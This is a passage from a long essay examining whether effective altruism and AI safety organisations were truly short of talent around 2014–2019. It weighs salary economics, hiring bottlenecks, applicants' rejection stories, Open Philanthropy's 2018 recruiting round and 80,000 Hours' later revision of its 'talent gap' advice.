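If a leader would give up $1 million in donations to keep someone who earns $70,000 a year, it seems odd that the organisation doesn't offer a higher salary and hire another person. Vipul Naik made this objection in *On the concept of "talent-constrained" organizations* (2014), twenty months before Todd's article. He had in mind organisations that would rather get one outstanding person than enough extra money to hire several people at their current salaries, and he asked why they didn't offer outstanding people higher pay.

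Naik considered several explanations. One was that an organisation might be willing to give up a future donation for a new employee but have no spare cash to raise pay now. He thought "talent-constrained" was the wrong name for that. He was also unconvinced that suitable people were very rare. People decide where to apply partly on what they hear about pay, so an employer that never advertises a high salary may never hear from people it would pay that much. He found it more plausible that large pay gaps would upset colleagues, or that an altruistic organisation would want people who cared enough to work for less. His least charitable explanation was that employers and donors had an irrational dislike of high salaries.

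80,000 Hours' 2015 article addressed the objection in a parenthesis, saying that labour and capital are not perfect substitutes and that there are many types of labour. This explains how a researcher can be worth far more than extra money, but not why an employer could not hire that researcher with a better offer.

### What the leaders said in 2017

In its 2017 survey, 80,000 Hours asked leaders how they might spend more money on attracting people, and what side effects would stop them. It published sixteen answers anonymously, so readers cannot tell which came from AI safety organisations.

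One respondent guessed that raising salaries by 50 per cent would increase hires by about 10 per cent, because the higher pay would sway one candidate in ten. Existing staff might also become 5 to 10 per cent more productive and be more likely to stay. But the organisation would probably want to raise everybody's pay, so its total costs would rise by about 30 per cent.

Four other leaders also worried that existing staff would resent a newcomer on a higher salary unless they got a raise too. One of the four thought high salaries would look bad to donors and do little to attract the best people, since the most suitable candidates were also the most altruistic. Another leader faced institutional limits on pay. FHI and CSER, which both had staff in the sample, belonged to universities, where employers often have to follow a fixed pay scale. The same leader said too few people had the relevant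 skills, and another wrote that qualified people "just don't really exist".

### What one more hire costs if everyone gets a raise

The point about existing staff makes a large difference to the cost. 80,000 Hours gave the example of an organisation with ten staff on equal pay that has to raise salaries by 10 per cent to attract one more person. If the old salary is w, the yearly pay bill changes as follows:

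before: 10 × w = 10w

after: 11 × 1.1w = 12.1w

The new person receives 1.1w but adds 2.1w to the pay bill, about double the old salary.

More generally, let e be the percentage rise in staff for each 1 per cent rise in pay. One more worker then costs approximately

marginal cost = w × (1 + 1/e)

Here w is the new person's own pay and w/e is the cost of everybody else's raise. In the ten-person example e is 1, and the formula gives 2w instead of 2.1w because it is exact only for very small changes. The respondent guessed that 50 per cent more pay would bring 10 per cent more hires, which makes e 0.2, so each extra worker costs about six times the old salary. The exact figure for the full 50 per cent raise is 6.5 times.

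This assumes that 10 per cent more hires means 10 per cent more staff, which is true only in the long run. Suppose an organisation has 20 staff, loses five a year and hires five. It has to give everyone a 50 per cent raise at once, but in the first year it gains only half a person, at a cost of more than 20 old salaries per extra worker. The cost falls to 6.5 salaries once the higher rate of hiring has raised the staff to 22. If the original 20 also become 5 to 10 per cent more productive, that is equivalent to another one or two workers, and the long-run cost falls to between three and four and a half salaries.

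The table compares the simpler figures with the yearly equivalents of the median values leaders placed on recent hires. The salaries are assumptions.

| | Junior hire | Senior hire |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed salary | $60,000 | $100,000 |
| Cost of one more hire at 2.1 salaries | $126,000 | $210,000 |
| Cost of one more hire at 6 salaries | $360,000 | $600,000 |
| Stated value per year, 2017 | $83,000 | $333,000 |
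| Stated value per year, 2018 | $150,000 | $1 million |

The leaders' reluctance makes sense for junior staff. At six salaries, a general raise costs more than twice the higher of the two stated values. Even at 2.1 salaries, the cost and the benefit are close, and a new hire is worth less than a colleague who has already proved good at the job.

The objection is much stronger for senior staff. A general raise costing six salaries would have been too expensive on the 2017 value but well worth it on the 2018 one. The organisation might not even need a general raise. If it had three senior researchers on $100,000, it could double their pay and hire a fourth at the same rate for an extra $500,000 a year, half of what the median leader in 2018 said a senior hire was worth. A leader who gave that answer but wouldn't double the pay must have doubted that anyone suitable would come, doubted the $1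 million figure, or worried about something other than the cost.

80,000 Hours partly accepted this in November 2018. It advised organisations short of people for a particular role to seriously consider paying more for it, though it did not expect higher pay to solve the whole problem.

An organisation that raises pay for one role may find it difficult not to raise it for others. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had written notes on the question for CEA, argued in a comment on Naik's post that high pay spreads even if nobody cares about fairness. A salary normally falls between the most an employer would pay and the least the worker would accept. Once people know that an employer has paid one person a lot, others with similar skills can hold out for the same.

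### What AI safety organisations paid

Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, told Naik he thought the main explanation was fairness among colleagues, followed by an aversion to high salaries and then a real lack of talented people. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI at the time, agreed with this order. He admitted that he had repeatedly resisted higher salaries, and in retrospect he thought MIRI's board had been right to be less timid in two cases. His big worry now was that donors in effective altruism might prefer "martyr-ish salaries", and he was relieved that GiveWell's founders still earned substantially more than he did.

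So in 2014 at least one AI safety organisation kept pay low partly for reasons unrelated to the supply of researchers. But higher pay might not have brought MIRI the people it wanted. Another commenter asked whether anyone could name a person MIRI would hire if money were no object, and suggested offering the mathematician Terence Tao $10 million a year. Muehlhauser replied that a researcher without a real interest in the problem would drift towards work that suited their own career. He said he knew of no outstanding mathematician who wanted to do MIRI's kind of research but would only do it for a high salary, and that he would have asked donors to fund such a hire. This is fairly good evidence against the simplest version of the objection, although Naik could reply that such a person had no reason to contact MIRI while it was known for paying little.

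Pay in EA organisations had improved by the time of the later surveys. In the discussion of his essay *A framework for thinking about the EA labor market*, Jon Behar quoted a 2017 page from 80,000 Hours that gave starting salaries of about $50,000 in the United States and £25,000 in Britain. Senior staff in the United States earned $60,000 to $180,000. Howie Lempel, by then at 80,000 Hours, replied that entry-level pay at the most competitive organisations was now about $50,000 to $80,000 in expensive cities. He thought this matched or exceeded pay for similar jobs at comparable nonprofits.

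These figures describe EA organisations in general. A machine learning researcher would more likely have compared MIRI's offer with one from a company laboratory. AI Impacts roughly assumed that someone became about ten times as expensive by moving from a lightly funded nonprofit to OpenAI. That estimate includes costs besides salary, but it suggests a gap far too large for a 10 per cent raise to close.

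Behar wanted to call an organisation talent constrained only if it lacked people despite offering competitive pay. By his definition, some of the shortage leaders reported was a funding gap, because they lacked the money to compete or would not spend it. He thought low pay deterred experienced people most, since they would have to give up larger salaries and were more likely to have children and mortgages. Leaders said these were the people they needed most.

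A commenter told Behar that he had often heard a different argument, that people drawn by an organisation's mission may hardly care whether they get 60 or 90 per cent of the market rate, so a raise within that range attracts almost nobody new. Behar agreed that some people were like this, but others, equally able and committed, had student loans or ageing parents and couldn't consider a job at 60 per cent. *On Meeting the Legitimate Needs of Mid-Career Talent*, a later essay, describes experienced people who accept a pay cut for work they believe in, but only up to a point. If there is such a threshold, e is not a constant. A small raise may achieve nothing, while a larger one may make the job possible for many people. A leader who had tried only small raises would conclude that pay didn't matter.

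80,000 Hours also warned that higher salaries can attract people who do the job for the wrong reasons. This worry is more serious in AI safety than in most fields because, as Todd had argued in 2015, it is hard to check day to day whether a researcher is making progress on the problem the employer cares about. *Considerations on Compensation* argues for competitive pay but concedes that some applicants might only pretend to share the organisation's aims. Low pay is a crude test of motivation, however, because it favours people who can afford to earn little and, as another commenter told Behar, may also favour weaker candidates who have no better offer.

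### How fast a small organisation can grow

Higher pay can bring in more applicants, but somebody still has to choose and train them. GiveWell's *We can't (simply) buy capacity* (2013) explained why GiveWell was growing slowly even though it had money for more staff. A new analyst tended to reduce GiveWell's output at first, because senior staff had to train the person and check the results. Skipping the checks had led to significant problems. Some hires and trial hires never saved as much time as they took up, though the successful ones saved many times more.

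GiveWell also found it very hard to predict which candidates would succeed. Some of its outstanding hires had looked borderline on their CVs and in interviews, and some apparent stars had turned out badly. It therefore preferred trial periods, which took up more of senior staff's time. It rarely gave new people work of a kind that senior staff had not already done, because otherwise nobody could judge the results. Sometimes it could not hire because it had no suitable work to hand over. It could take six to twelve months or more from starting a search to a new person's first day.

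GiveWell could buy capacity for bookkeeping and simple web development, where it could define the job clearly and recognise relevant experience. In AI safety, funders could not say with confidence which lines of research would matter, and hardly anyone had done the work before, so GiveWell's argument probably applied even more strongly to MIRI and FHI than to GiveWell itself.

One reader asked whether higher salaries would have helped. Karnofsky replied that he did not believe pay had held GiveWell back, though he could not be sure what GiveWell would have done with more money. He added that some people needed substantially more pay than others even when they strongly believed in the mission.

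80,000 Hours gave a similar explanation in its October 2018 forum post on slow hiring. The surveyed organisations had hired roughly 30 to 50 people over the previous year, or about two each. 80,000 Hours had itself followed the standard advice to hire slowly, which it received at Y Combinator, a programme for start-ups. One reason for the advice is that a larger team has many more relationships that can go wrong. Doubling a team from ten to twenty people, for example, raises the number of pairs from 45 to 190. Another reason is that one disgruntled employee can demoralise a small team and temporarily undo the work of several good hires.

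Many organisations also would not trust a new person with high-stakes work without long training, because even someone who usually does well may make a serious mistake through inexperience. Some held unusual moral views, so they could not rely on common sense to keep a new colleague acting in line with the team, and they turned away people who looked suitable on paper.

80,000 Hours suggested thinking of such an organisation as having a fixed number of hiring places each year. An organisation of ten people that decides to grow by at most 30 per cent, for example, has three places. If 12 applicants could do the job well, it rejects nine of them, and offering a higher salary would only increase the number it rejects. It would still gain a lot from filling each place with someone better. Its leader could therefore truthfully say that good hires were worth a great deal of money while turning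 away people who could have done the work.

In the discussion of Naik's post, the writer Gwern suggested that employers are short of people whose talent they can reliably recognise. Carl Shulman pointed out that law firms and consultancies raise pay steeply for those who prove themselves, while many others leave. This partly solves the problem, but it requires a steady supply of juniors and a good way of judging their work. An AI safety group with three places a year had few juniors to compare, and it might not know for years whether their research was any good.

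Money could still have helped indirectly. Two leaders in the 2017 survey said that with more money they would move staff time from fundraising to recruitment. Managers in the 2016 survey had spent more time on fundraising than on hiring. If a funder had guaranteed their budgets for several years, they could in principle have more than doubled the time they spent on hiring. GiveWell cared more about predictable income over several years than about cash in the bank, because it hoped to keep a new employee for at least that long.

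### Too few people or too few places?

If ten more people as good as the last successful hire had applied at the existing salary, a leader who thought qualified people didn't exist would have wanted to hire them. So would a leader whose university limited pay, although in that case suitable people may have been available all along for higher pay. But if nobody was free to supervise them, the organisation would have had an entry bottleneck and turned most of the ten away.

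Only two of the sixteen leaders who answered in 2017 plainly described a lack of qualified people. About half talked about finding, testing or training people, and one of them thought the bottleneck was building trust and providing training, not a lack of candidates with potential. Sixteen anonymous answers are not enough to establish which problem was more common in AI safety, but they do not support the idea that leaders had searched thoroughly and found no suitable candidates. 80,000 Hours wrote that several organisations in the 2018 survey reported being short of neither skills nor funding, and suggested that management capacity might be what limited them.

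At MIRI, it was hard to tell whether talented people were lacking or the organisation was failing to recognise them. Muehlhauser believed there was a real lack, because the world does not train people for MIRI's research as it trains programmers. But Nate Soares, one of MIRI's good hires, had no research publications when he arrived and had learned logic and model theory only a few months earlier. Muehlhauser thought other good hires were probably available, but he did not know how to recognise them.

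## Were able applicants really in short supply?

The leaders answered the surveys as employers. In early 2019, a rejected applicant described the same job market in *After one year of applying for EA jobs*, posted on the EA Forum under a pseudonym. The writer had applied for 20 positions in twelve months, spent seven or eight full working weeks on the applications, and received no offer. Several readers replied with similar stories. Critics of the talent claim took such accounts as evidence of an entry bottleneck: many people could do the work, but organisations could not assess, train or place them.

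### Twenty applications and no offer

The applicant had ranked 16th among about 6,000 German medical students and had published eight peer-reviewed papers while studying. The listed hours for all the applications total almost 300. The application to FHI's Research Scholars Programme took 50 hours and ended in rejection after a second work test. Applications for two other jobs, as chief of staff in MacAskill's office and as head of research operations at an Oxford institute, took 32 hours each, including a work trial.

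Only 15 of the 20 applications were refused, including one for a grant. The applicant withdrew from three others, one employer decided to hire nobody, and another never replied. But five of the refusals seem to have come at the final stage, so several employers must have thought this person might be able to do the job.

None of the 20 positions was in technical AI safety research. The closest were support roles, such as project manager for FHI's AI governance group and chief operating officer at Ought, which the applicant gave up because of visa problems. The account is therefore good evidence about competition for general research and management jobs at organisations concerned with the long-run future, but it provides very little evidence about machine learning researchers.

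Two people who replied had done better, and had applied to more AI employers. One had spent about 100 hours on seven applications in 2018 and received three offers: a six-week internship, a place at AI Safety Camp, and a place on the same FHI programme that had rejected the pseudonymous applicant. This person also spent 175 hours studying machine learning before applying to OpenAI's Fellows programme, which took more than six months to reject them. The other accepted a job at CEA and also had an offer from CHAI for a communications and assistant's post that seemed to have attracted very few candidates. Competition evidently varied a lot between posts, even among a small group of employers.

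### More than a hundred strong applicants for five jobs

Open Philanthropy's 2018 search for research analysts is better evidence than individual stories, because here an employer reported on its own applicants. Luke Muehlhauser, who had earlier run MIRI, led the search. Muehlhauser (2019), in *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting*, gave these numbers:

| Group | People |
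|---|---|
| Applicants with very strong résumés who also seemed committed to the mission | More than 100 |
| Applicants who did best on the work tests | 58 |
| Invited to a three-month trial | 17 |
| Took part in the trial | 12 |
| Hired | 5, one of them without a trial |

One applicant put the number of applications at "many hundreds". The search lasted from February to December, and Coefficient Giving's *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019* describes it as a full-year effort.

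Applicants sent a résumé, did three paid work tests and had an interview before the trial. Even so, staff usually could not tell who suited the job until about two months into the trial, and Muehlhauser doubted they could cut that time to less than four to six weeks. Much of the work was new to Open Philanthropy, which had no finished examples to show people and was still finding out what some of the work should look like.

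He mainly concluded that Open Philanthropy had a strong pool of available people but a weak ability to assess and use them. He suspected that several people it had turned down could excel there in future. Better training materials might take years to complete, and in the meantime Open Philanthropy planned to try out far fewer people at a time.

The trial was also expensive. Twelve people working for three months comes to 36 months of salary. Open Philanthropy offered three months' severance to anyone who did not get a job, which adds another 24 months if all eight of those people received it. In that case, it paid five years of salary to choose four people, not counting the time of the staff who supervised them.

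The results also show how much an applicant's contacts mattered. Of the 58 people who did best on the tests, 90 per cent had heard about the job through several sources in Open Philanthropy's existing networks, and none had come from cold outreach. The best people may already have been in those networks, or equally able outsiders may have scored lower. Muehlhauser thought one of the tests might have unduly rewarded familiarity with particular ideas, which people in the networks were more likely to have.

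Nearly everyone in this round's trial worked on an evaluation of Open Philanthropy's farm animal welfare programme, so the round was not about AI safety either. But generalist researchers were the type of talent leaders most often wanted for their own organisations in 2017. A year later, one of the best-funded employers in the movement had more than a hundred strong applicants for that kind of work and hired five.

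### What an acceptance rate can tell you

In May 2019, 80,000 Hours estimated that the 20 or so organisations had about 20 to 40 openings a year between them, fewer than a large consulting firm has. It put each application's chance of success at under 10 per cent, and sometimes well under.

A person with a 10 per cent chance each time would expect two offers from 20 applications. If the results were independent, the chance of getting none would be

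0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

or about one in eight. With a 5 per cent chance each time, it would be more than one in three. Twenty failures in a row are miserable, but they are not strong evidence that the applicant was unsuitable, or that the employers were choosing badly.

A low acceptance rate also doesn't show how many people were looking for work. Suppose there are 30 openings a year and each attracts ten applications. If every applicant applies ten times, the 300 applications come from only 30 people, one for each job. Open Philanthropy's figures are more informative because they count individual people who applied to a single employer, although some of them presumably applied elsewhere too.

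The best public figure for applicant numbers at AI safety employers is an informal estimate. In a 2019 forum discussion, *unsolicited career advice*, someone who had spent time at or around MIRI, Ought and FHI said that a research or operations role commonly drew about a hundred applicants, usually including tens from within effective altruism. Another participant asked how anyone could tell which applicants shared the movement's aims. The estimate also combines research and operations roles, and a hundred applicants for an operations job at MIRI would not show that it had even five candidates for its mathematical research.

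### Two labour markets

Some of the disagreement may have arisen because people used one word for two kinds of job. A commenter whom another participant called Greg suggested this on 14 October 2018, under the post by 80000_Hours on slow hiring. He was describing organisations concerned with the long-run future, which include most AI safety employers.

In his view, such organisations would take almost anyone who met the standard for a senior role. Such people can already run a research group, manage an organisation's operations, or have a record of expertise in a subject. They need little supervision, and some can supervise others. A capable person a few years out of university finds these skills hard to acquire and even harder to demonstrate.

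Junior roles have broader criteria and are partly meant to train people. An excellent junior candidate may still be worth much more than a very good one. But there will not be enough places for all the talented people who apply, because even a manager who only trained junior staff could not look after dozens of them.

Greg called this a hunch and offered no data, but it does explain how leaders could honestly complain of a talent shortage while very able graduates kept being rejected. It also links the two problems. If one experienced research manager can supervise four newcomers, a field that lacks ten such managers also lacks forty junior places, which applicants see as a shortage of jobs.

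Outside AI safety, some employers were not short of senior people either. Peter Hurford, who was hiring for Rethink Priorities and two other groups, reported in October 2018 that he had no trouble finding junior staff. He was even "turning down really strong applicants we would otherwise really love to hire" for senior posts, according to a quotation in agent18's *An analysis on if EA is Talent constrained*. He was limited by money, management capacity, and a wish not to harm the team by growing too fast. For these groups, Todd's claim was nearly the opposite of the truth, since more money could have paid for people who had already applied.

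agent18's examples do not all point the same way. Charity Entrepreneurship, which trains people to found charities, had about 20 places on its 2019 programme but accepted only 17 people. Founders were apparently scarcer than researchers, though 17 out of 20 is hardly a severe shortage.

### Willing people whom AI strategy could not use

The clearest account of an entry bottleneck in AI safety came from Carrick Flynn, who had been FHI's main recruiter for over a year. He also managed its AI strategy programme, which studied how humanity could best handle the arrival of advanced AI. In *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*, Flynn (2017) wrote that most people who wanted to work in this area, even extremely talented ones, would find it difficult to contribute directly in the near term. The post gave his personal opinion, and it now carries a note saying that he no longer endorses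 it.

Flynn's reason was that nobody had yet turned the field's largest questions into ones that ordinary researchers could answer. The field had no overall strategy, and he thought it needed one to judge well whether governments should want tighter or looser intellectual property law for machine learning, or whether a country should have a national AI laboratory. He also thought that acting too early could do lasting harm because a law is hard to reverse, so work on putting policies into practice mostly had to wait.

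The people who could make progress were good at what he called disentanglement research, which means working out what the concepts and questions should be for a confused topic. He gave Nick Bostrom as the best example and said he had tried it and failed. The skill seemed rare and not closely related to other talents. He knew no good way to identify people who had it except by checking whether they had already done such research successfully, which does little to help a recruiter assess newcomers.

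Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each good disentanglement researcher produces enough clear questions to employ ten other people. A field with three of them can use 30 others. If 200 people are willing to help, 170 have nothing useful to do yet. One more volunteer would add almost nothing, but one more disentanglement researcher would add their own work and create work for ten more people. By Todd's definition, this field is extremely short of one kind of talent and has a surplus of the rest. A general appeal for talented people would mostly attract the kinds it already has in surplus.

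Flynn also described a more ordinary shortage, of operations staff. FHI alone needed to fill four operations posts within a few months, other groups had similar gaps, and it was hard to build research teams without these staff. He asked the people he couldn't place to gain skills and find influential positions, especially in government, because the field might suddenly need large numbers of them once the strategy became clearer. That advice makes sense if the questions become clearer in time, but people who follow it bear most of the risk that the questions stay unclear.

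He was writing about strategy and policy. A technical researcher could at least learn machine learning from established courses and practise on known problems, as the applicant to OpenAI's Fellows programme had done. But research directions in technical safety were unsettled too.

### Who would assess new projects?

If existing organisations could grow only slowly, people could still start new ones. A forum post of 9 March 2019 argued that this was not happening because the movement had too few people to vet new projects. Its author estimated that at least 10 to 20 young organisations would have liked to use the movement's money to employ its surplus of talented people, and personally knew at least five of the founders.

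The author considered two explanations for why these groups were not getting grants. Grantmakers might have judged them too weak, or might have lacked the time to assess them properly and so preferred organisations they already knew. Two cases supported the second explanation. One group reached the interview stage, then learned that the funder lacked the expertise to judge projects on existential risk and relied heavily on references. Another approached four funders. Three deferred to the fourth, which postponed its decision from November to December and then until after the holidays, and once said it lacked the capacity to review the application sufficiently.

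Grantmakers only partly agreed. Denise Melchin helped manage a fund for projects that support the movement itself. Its first open round had just drawn significantly fewer applications than expected, and its managers had time to consider more. They funded roughly a quarter of the applications, about half were clearly below their standard, and the rest were borderline. She thought her area was short of mentoring and active outreach, not vetting. A year later she said this was still true, with about 12 applications in each round.

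Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy thought "vetting" was roughly the right diagnosis but too narrow. She said funders had already made some of the easiest grants, and each remaining one took more work. The case might be confusing, the team might be inexperienced or unknown to the funder, or the founder might have only a vague idea to refine. She wanted more experienced grantmakers and mentors. Jan Kulveit of FHI pointed out that a grantmaker often has to consult experts, and that the few people whose opinion settles the matter are very busy.

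Kulveit's point applies most directly to AI safety, since few people who cared about the long-run risks knew machine learning as well as Dario Amodei, whose support had mattered so much in the FLI grant round. Melchin's evidence concerns movement-building projects, and she said that other areas differed, but it does show that time to read applications was not the only thing missing. If a founder needs months of advice before the project is worth funding, giving that advice also takes senior people's time.

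### Which causes were short of people?

Another forum contributor argued that people were misunderstanding each other because they treated the movement as a single labour market. This contributor estimated the gaps for each cause separately. Global poverty needed about ten more people and another $86 million, which would take 1,720 donors giving $50,000 a year each. Animal welfare needed more than 100 more people. AI safety needed around 50 more people but very little more money, and its organisations were already turning large funders away from many projects.

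The contributor had little confidence in the exact numbers, especially the one for AI. The estimate of a small funding gap is also hard to reconcile with the fact that groups such as GCRI and Median Group had hardly any money for the people they already had. Still, if the field was short 50 people, that could have been an enormous gap for its size and yet far too small to employ everyone who read 80,000 Hours and wanted to help. The hundred strong applicants to Open Philanthropy could not simply have filled it, because many of the roles would have required technical skills or management experience.

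### Three explanations compared

The accounts so far suggest three explanations for why leaders reported a shortage. They make different predictions about what an employer would see:

| Explanation | Applicants per post | The runner-up | Effect of higher pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few able people | Few good ones, perhaps among many weak ones | Much worse than the first choice, or nobody suitable | Small, unless able people in other fields would move |
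| Few senior people | Many good ones for junior posts, few for senior posts | Close behind in junior posts, far behind in senior ones | Might attract senior people from other employers, but would do little for junior posts |
| Little capacity to assess and train | Many good ones | Able, but hard to tell apart from the first choice | A longer queue, unless the money frees managers' time |

The number of good applicants for general research jobs is strong evidence against a shortage of able people. Open Philanthropy and Hurford both reported strong candidates whom they did not hire. The evidence against a shortage is much weaker for technical AI safety research, where MIRI may have had a hundred applicants and found only one or two who could do its kind of mathematics.

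The best figures on runners-up are the 2024 means from Rethink Priorities. They imply that the second choice provided about two thirds of the value of the first in both junior and senior posts, which doesn't support a much steeper drop among senior candidates. But the leaders surveyed mostly worked on building the movement, so their experience may not apply to AI laboratories in 2018.

Nobody seems to have tested the effect of pay. The leader who guessed that a 50 per cent raise would bring 10 per cent more hires could have been working under any of the three conditions. MIRI or FHI could have tested this by advertising one senior research post at double the usual salary and reporting how many candidates it would have been happy to hire. Finding none would have made the talent claim look much stronger, while finding five would have shown that low pay was part of the problem.

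The evidence best fits a shortage of senior staff and a shortage of capacity to assess and train people. The two are hard to separate, because assessing and training people would largely have been the job of senior staff. Muehlhauser adds that Open Philanthropy had not yet defined the work well enough to explain it to a newcomer. More managers alone would not have fixed that. Flynn similarly thought that people working on AI strategy had not yet defined its questions.

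### Many applicants, few suitable ones

Defenders of the talent claim had a good reply to the applicants' stories. A job can attract a hundred people, ninety of them clever, and still suit only two. 80,000 Hours argued that most roles at these organisations required knowledge of many aspects of effective altruism, that very few people had it, and that employers might already have hired most of those who did. The gap between the best remaining candidate and the next could then be large. On this view, the shortage of people who could do these jobs well explains both the high value employers said they placed on hires and the high rejection rates.

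Open Philanthropy's hiring results give this reply some support. Three of its five hires might well not have applied without personal encouragement. Even though more than a hundred people with excellent résumés applied, it still gained a lot from finding a few more suitable candidates.

But an employer can only say who looked suitable after its own process. Suppose 100 people apply and ten of them would excel. The employer has room for 12 trials, and its tests are good enough that four of the 12 people it picks are among the ten. It hires those four, which works out at three trials per hire. Six excellent people remain among the 88 it did not try. If it has no further way to tell them apart, finding each one would take about 15 more trials, or nearly four years of trial work at three months each. The employer will sensibly stop there. Its leader could then correctly say that good people are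 very hard to find, even though the employer had rejected six of them.

The dispute depends partly on what "talent" means. In *A naive analysis on if EA is Talent constrained*, agent18 took Todd's term to mean a lack of skilled people, not a limit in management or hiring. A commenter in the discussion with Hurford took nearly the opposite view, that being a talented applicant partly meant not using up managers' time or upsetting the team's culture. A volunteer who already knew the projects and had earned trust might therefore be more talented in this sense than a generally abler stranger.

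Employers rightly place more value on people they already trust. But if talent includes that trust, almost every organisation will be short of talent, and a graduate can't tell from the shortage whether more ability or training would help. Earning trust also requires the employer to spend time with the graduate, which studying mathematics does not.

Counts of rejections have other limits as evidence. People who succeed on their second application are less likely to write a long post about it, and the pseudonymous applicant agreed that 20 applications was unusual. Long searches are also common in other fields. One commenter knew of scientists who had applied for more than 50 professorships, which took over 100 hours, and people don't usually take this as proof that universities cannot recognise good researchers.

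An applicant can also look unsuitable one year and very suitable the next. Another forum member applied for about 30 roles in 2019, many of them at EA organisations, and got two offers. A year later, after some research experience at one of these organisations, they applied for about 11 roles and got four offers. The experience may have made them a better researcher, or it may have given employers a reason to trust someone who had been good enough all along. Either way, the first job improved their chances, and a field with few first jobs will produce few such applicants.

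### What the search cost applicants

The pseudonymous applicant found repeated rejection mentally hard and worried that it would cause resentment towards the movement. Another person, a recent graduate of a leading university, had made more than 20 unsuccessful applications in seven months. Their depression and anxiety had got worse, and they were losing their sense of belonging to effective altruism.

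Applying also took time that people could have spent on other things. The pseudonymous applicant had thought that a master's degree in machine learning, or a job anywhere in biosecurity, would be about as valuable as most of the 20 positions. But the emails the applicant received advertised the movement's own jobs, and after reading most of 80,000 Hours' advice and talking to dozens of people at conferences, the applicant believed that the organisations were desperate for staff and that getting hired would be easy. AI safety lost out if people spent months on work tests for administrative posts when they could have been learning machine learning.

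Applicants without savings were at a disadvantage. The person with three offers had started with more than $10,000 in savings and could have moved back in with well-off parents. A trip to San Francisco to look for jobs used up between a tenth and a half of those savings. Open Philanthropy paid applicants for its work tests partly for this reason. When others proposed making this a norm, someone pointed out that it would make hiring harder for organisations that were short of money. Someone else asked whether earning to give might then be a good choice after all.

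Denise Melchin had a similar search in 2018, when she applied for seven roles, all at EA organisations. Five rejected her, she withdrew from one, and visa rules kept her from taking up a three-month trial for the last. She later thought seven was far too few for anyone who really wanted a job. Being miserable had made it harder to judge her prospects, and she took a long time to give up on this path before moving into the British civil service.

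In October 2018, she had asked 80,000 Hours how much better the top hire would be if the number of applicants doubled. The improvement would have to outweigh the "burnt value" of all the extra applications, and doubling the number might also drive away people who could have been good candidates in later years. If 100 people spend an average of ten hours applying for one opening, they use 1,000 hours, or about half a working year. Another 100 applicants would use another 1,000 hours, for the chance of a somewhat better first choice.

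80,000 Hours agreed that there was a trade-off and was unsure how strongly to encourage people to apply. It had met people who nearly didn't apply because they thought the jobs were too competitive, and who then did very well in them. Blunt warnings would risk putting off people like them. The pseudonymous applicant made the more modest suggestion that employers say how many people had applied last time and how long the process would take, so that applicants could decide for themselves whether to spend 50 hours on it.

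## What did 80,000 Hours take back, and did its forecast hold?

80,000 Hours was already revising what it had told applicants while they were describing their rejections on the forum. On 12 November 2018, it published a list of nine misconceptions about talent gaps. Some parts of the list restate what a careful reader could have found in the 2015 article, but others change what a reader should do about a shortage.

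### Particular skills instead of talent

The main correction by 80,000 Hours was that a field is rarely short of talented people in general. It is short of people with a particular combination of skills and interests. For work on the long-term development of AI, the list was:

- machine learning researchers, especially those able to do field-defining work, who also understood AI safety and cared about it
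- operations staff who could run an academic institute or a nonprofit of fewer than 50 people, and who understood the issues
- strategy and policy researchers capable of disentanglement research, the rare skill that Flynn had described a year earlier
- people with the expertise and standing to take influential government posts, who were also knowledgeable about AI risk and dedicated to reducing it

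Nearly every item combines a professional skill with an understanding of the long-run problem, which quickly shrinks the pool of candidates. As a made-up example, suppose 5,000 people worldwide have the necessary machine learning training. If one in 20 of them can do field-defining work, and one in 25 of those cares about AI safety, only ten people fit the description.

This nearly reverses the message many readers had taken from the phrase "talent gap", which they understood as an invitation to any able person. 80,000 Hours now wrote that such a gap may be evidence that most people can't easily contribute, because narrow requirements often cause the gap. It added that people who fail to get these jobs may be extremely talented in other ways.

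Todd's 2015 definition already referred to a particular type of talent, so the correction withdrew a shorthand and left the definition unchanged. But the more precise claim is harder to test, because an employer that adds enough requirements will always be short of people who meet them all. Some of the listed requirements are also much easier to acquire than others. A good machine learning researcher might learn the main arguments about AI safety in a few months if somebody paid and supervised her. In her case, the field would be short of a few months' salary and a supervisor's time, but the list does not distinguish her from someone who could never do the work.

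### Short of staff and still hard to join

80,000 Hours also said that a shortage does not make a job easy to get. A typical hiring process accepts 1 to 10 per cent of applicants. An employer three times as keen to hire as the average may accept 3 to 30 per cent, which still means rejecting most applicants. 80,000 Hours suggested that organisations publish their usual ratio of applicants to hires, and the pseudonymous applicant asked for something similar a few months later.

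An organisation may also be short of both money and people, for example if it has a simple plan that needs many expensive specialists and little management. It may be short of neither if its main limit is that a larger team would be hard to coordinate or that it is unsure of its own plans. 80,000 Hours now listed eight kinds of bottleneck, including political influence and new ideas. In Flynn's account, AI strategy was short of ideas, so a large donation or a hundred willing graduates would not have helped much.

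The last admission on the list is that some posts that would have been hard to fill a couple of years earlier had recently drawn so many good applicants that employers could not tell the best ones apart. 80,000 Hours took this as a sign of progress and as a warning that bottlenecks change quickly. It did not name the posts, so they may not have been related to AI safety. But the warning is awkward for a careers adviser, because employers usually talk about their needs over the next year or so, whereas a student choosing what to study has to guess what a field will need in five to 20 years.

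Some of the other misconceptions were about where the shortages were. Shortages varied by cause, and global health was much shorter of money than work on global catastrophic risks. 80,000 Hours also had in mind many jobs in government, universities and companies, which could take on far more people than EA organisations could.

### What the warnings left in place

In April 2019, 80,000 Hours added a note to the top of the 2015 article saying that its use of the term had caused confusion and that naming specific skills was much more useful. It added the same note to the report of the 2017 survey, and left the original text, including the career advice, in place below both notes. A month later, it advised readers not to rely on the dollar values when choosing a career.

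80,000 Hours dropped the general phrase and stopped treating the survey figures as a guide to personal decisions, but it kept its recommendation. It still advised people who might be able to fill one of the specific shortages to make that their first priority, and it rarely thought they should earn to give instead. For everybody else, it still considered earning to give a good option, along with building skills and connections for later.

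80,000 Hours also kept its explanation of how the shortage arose. Large new funders, especially Open Philanthropy, had entered these fields from 2014 and created sudden demand for certain key people, whose numbers could not rise as fast. 80,000 Hours thought in 2018 that this bottleneck persisted.

The advice is more defensible in this form, but readers can't tell by reading it whether it applies to them. The 2015 article left them to decide whether people were scarcer than money, whereas after 2018 they had to find out whether they were among the scarce people. The employers who could tell them had little time to do so. 80,000 Hours admitted that fit is hard to predict, and told readers to try small tests first and always have a backup plan.

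### Three stages, as Todd saw them in 2020

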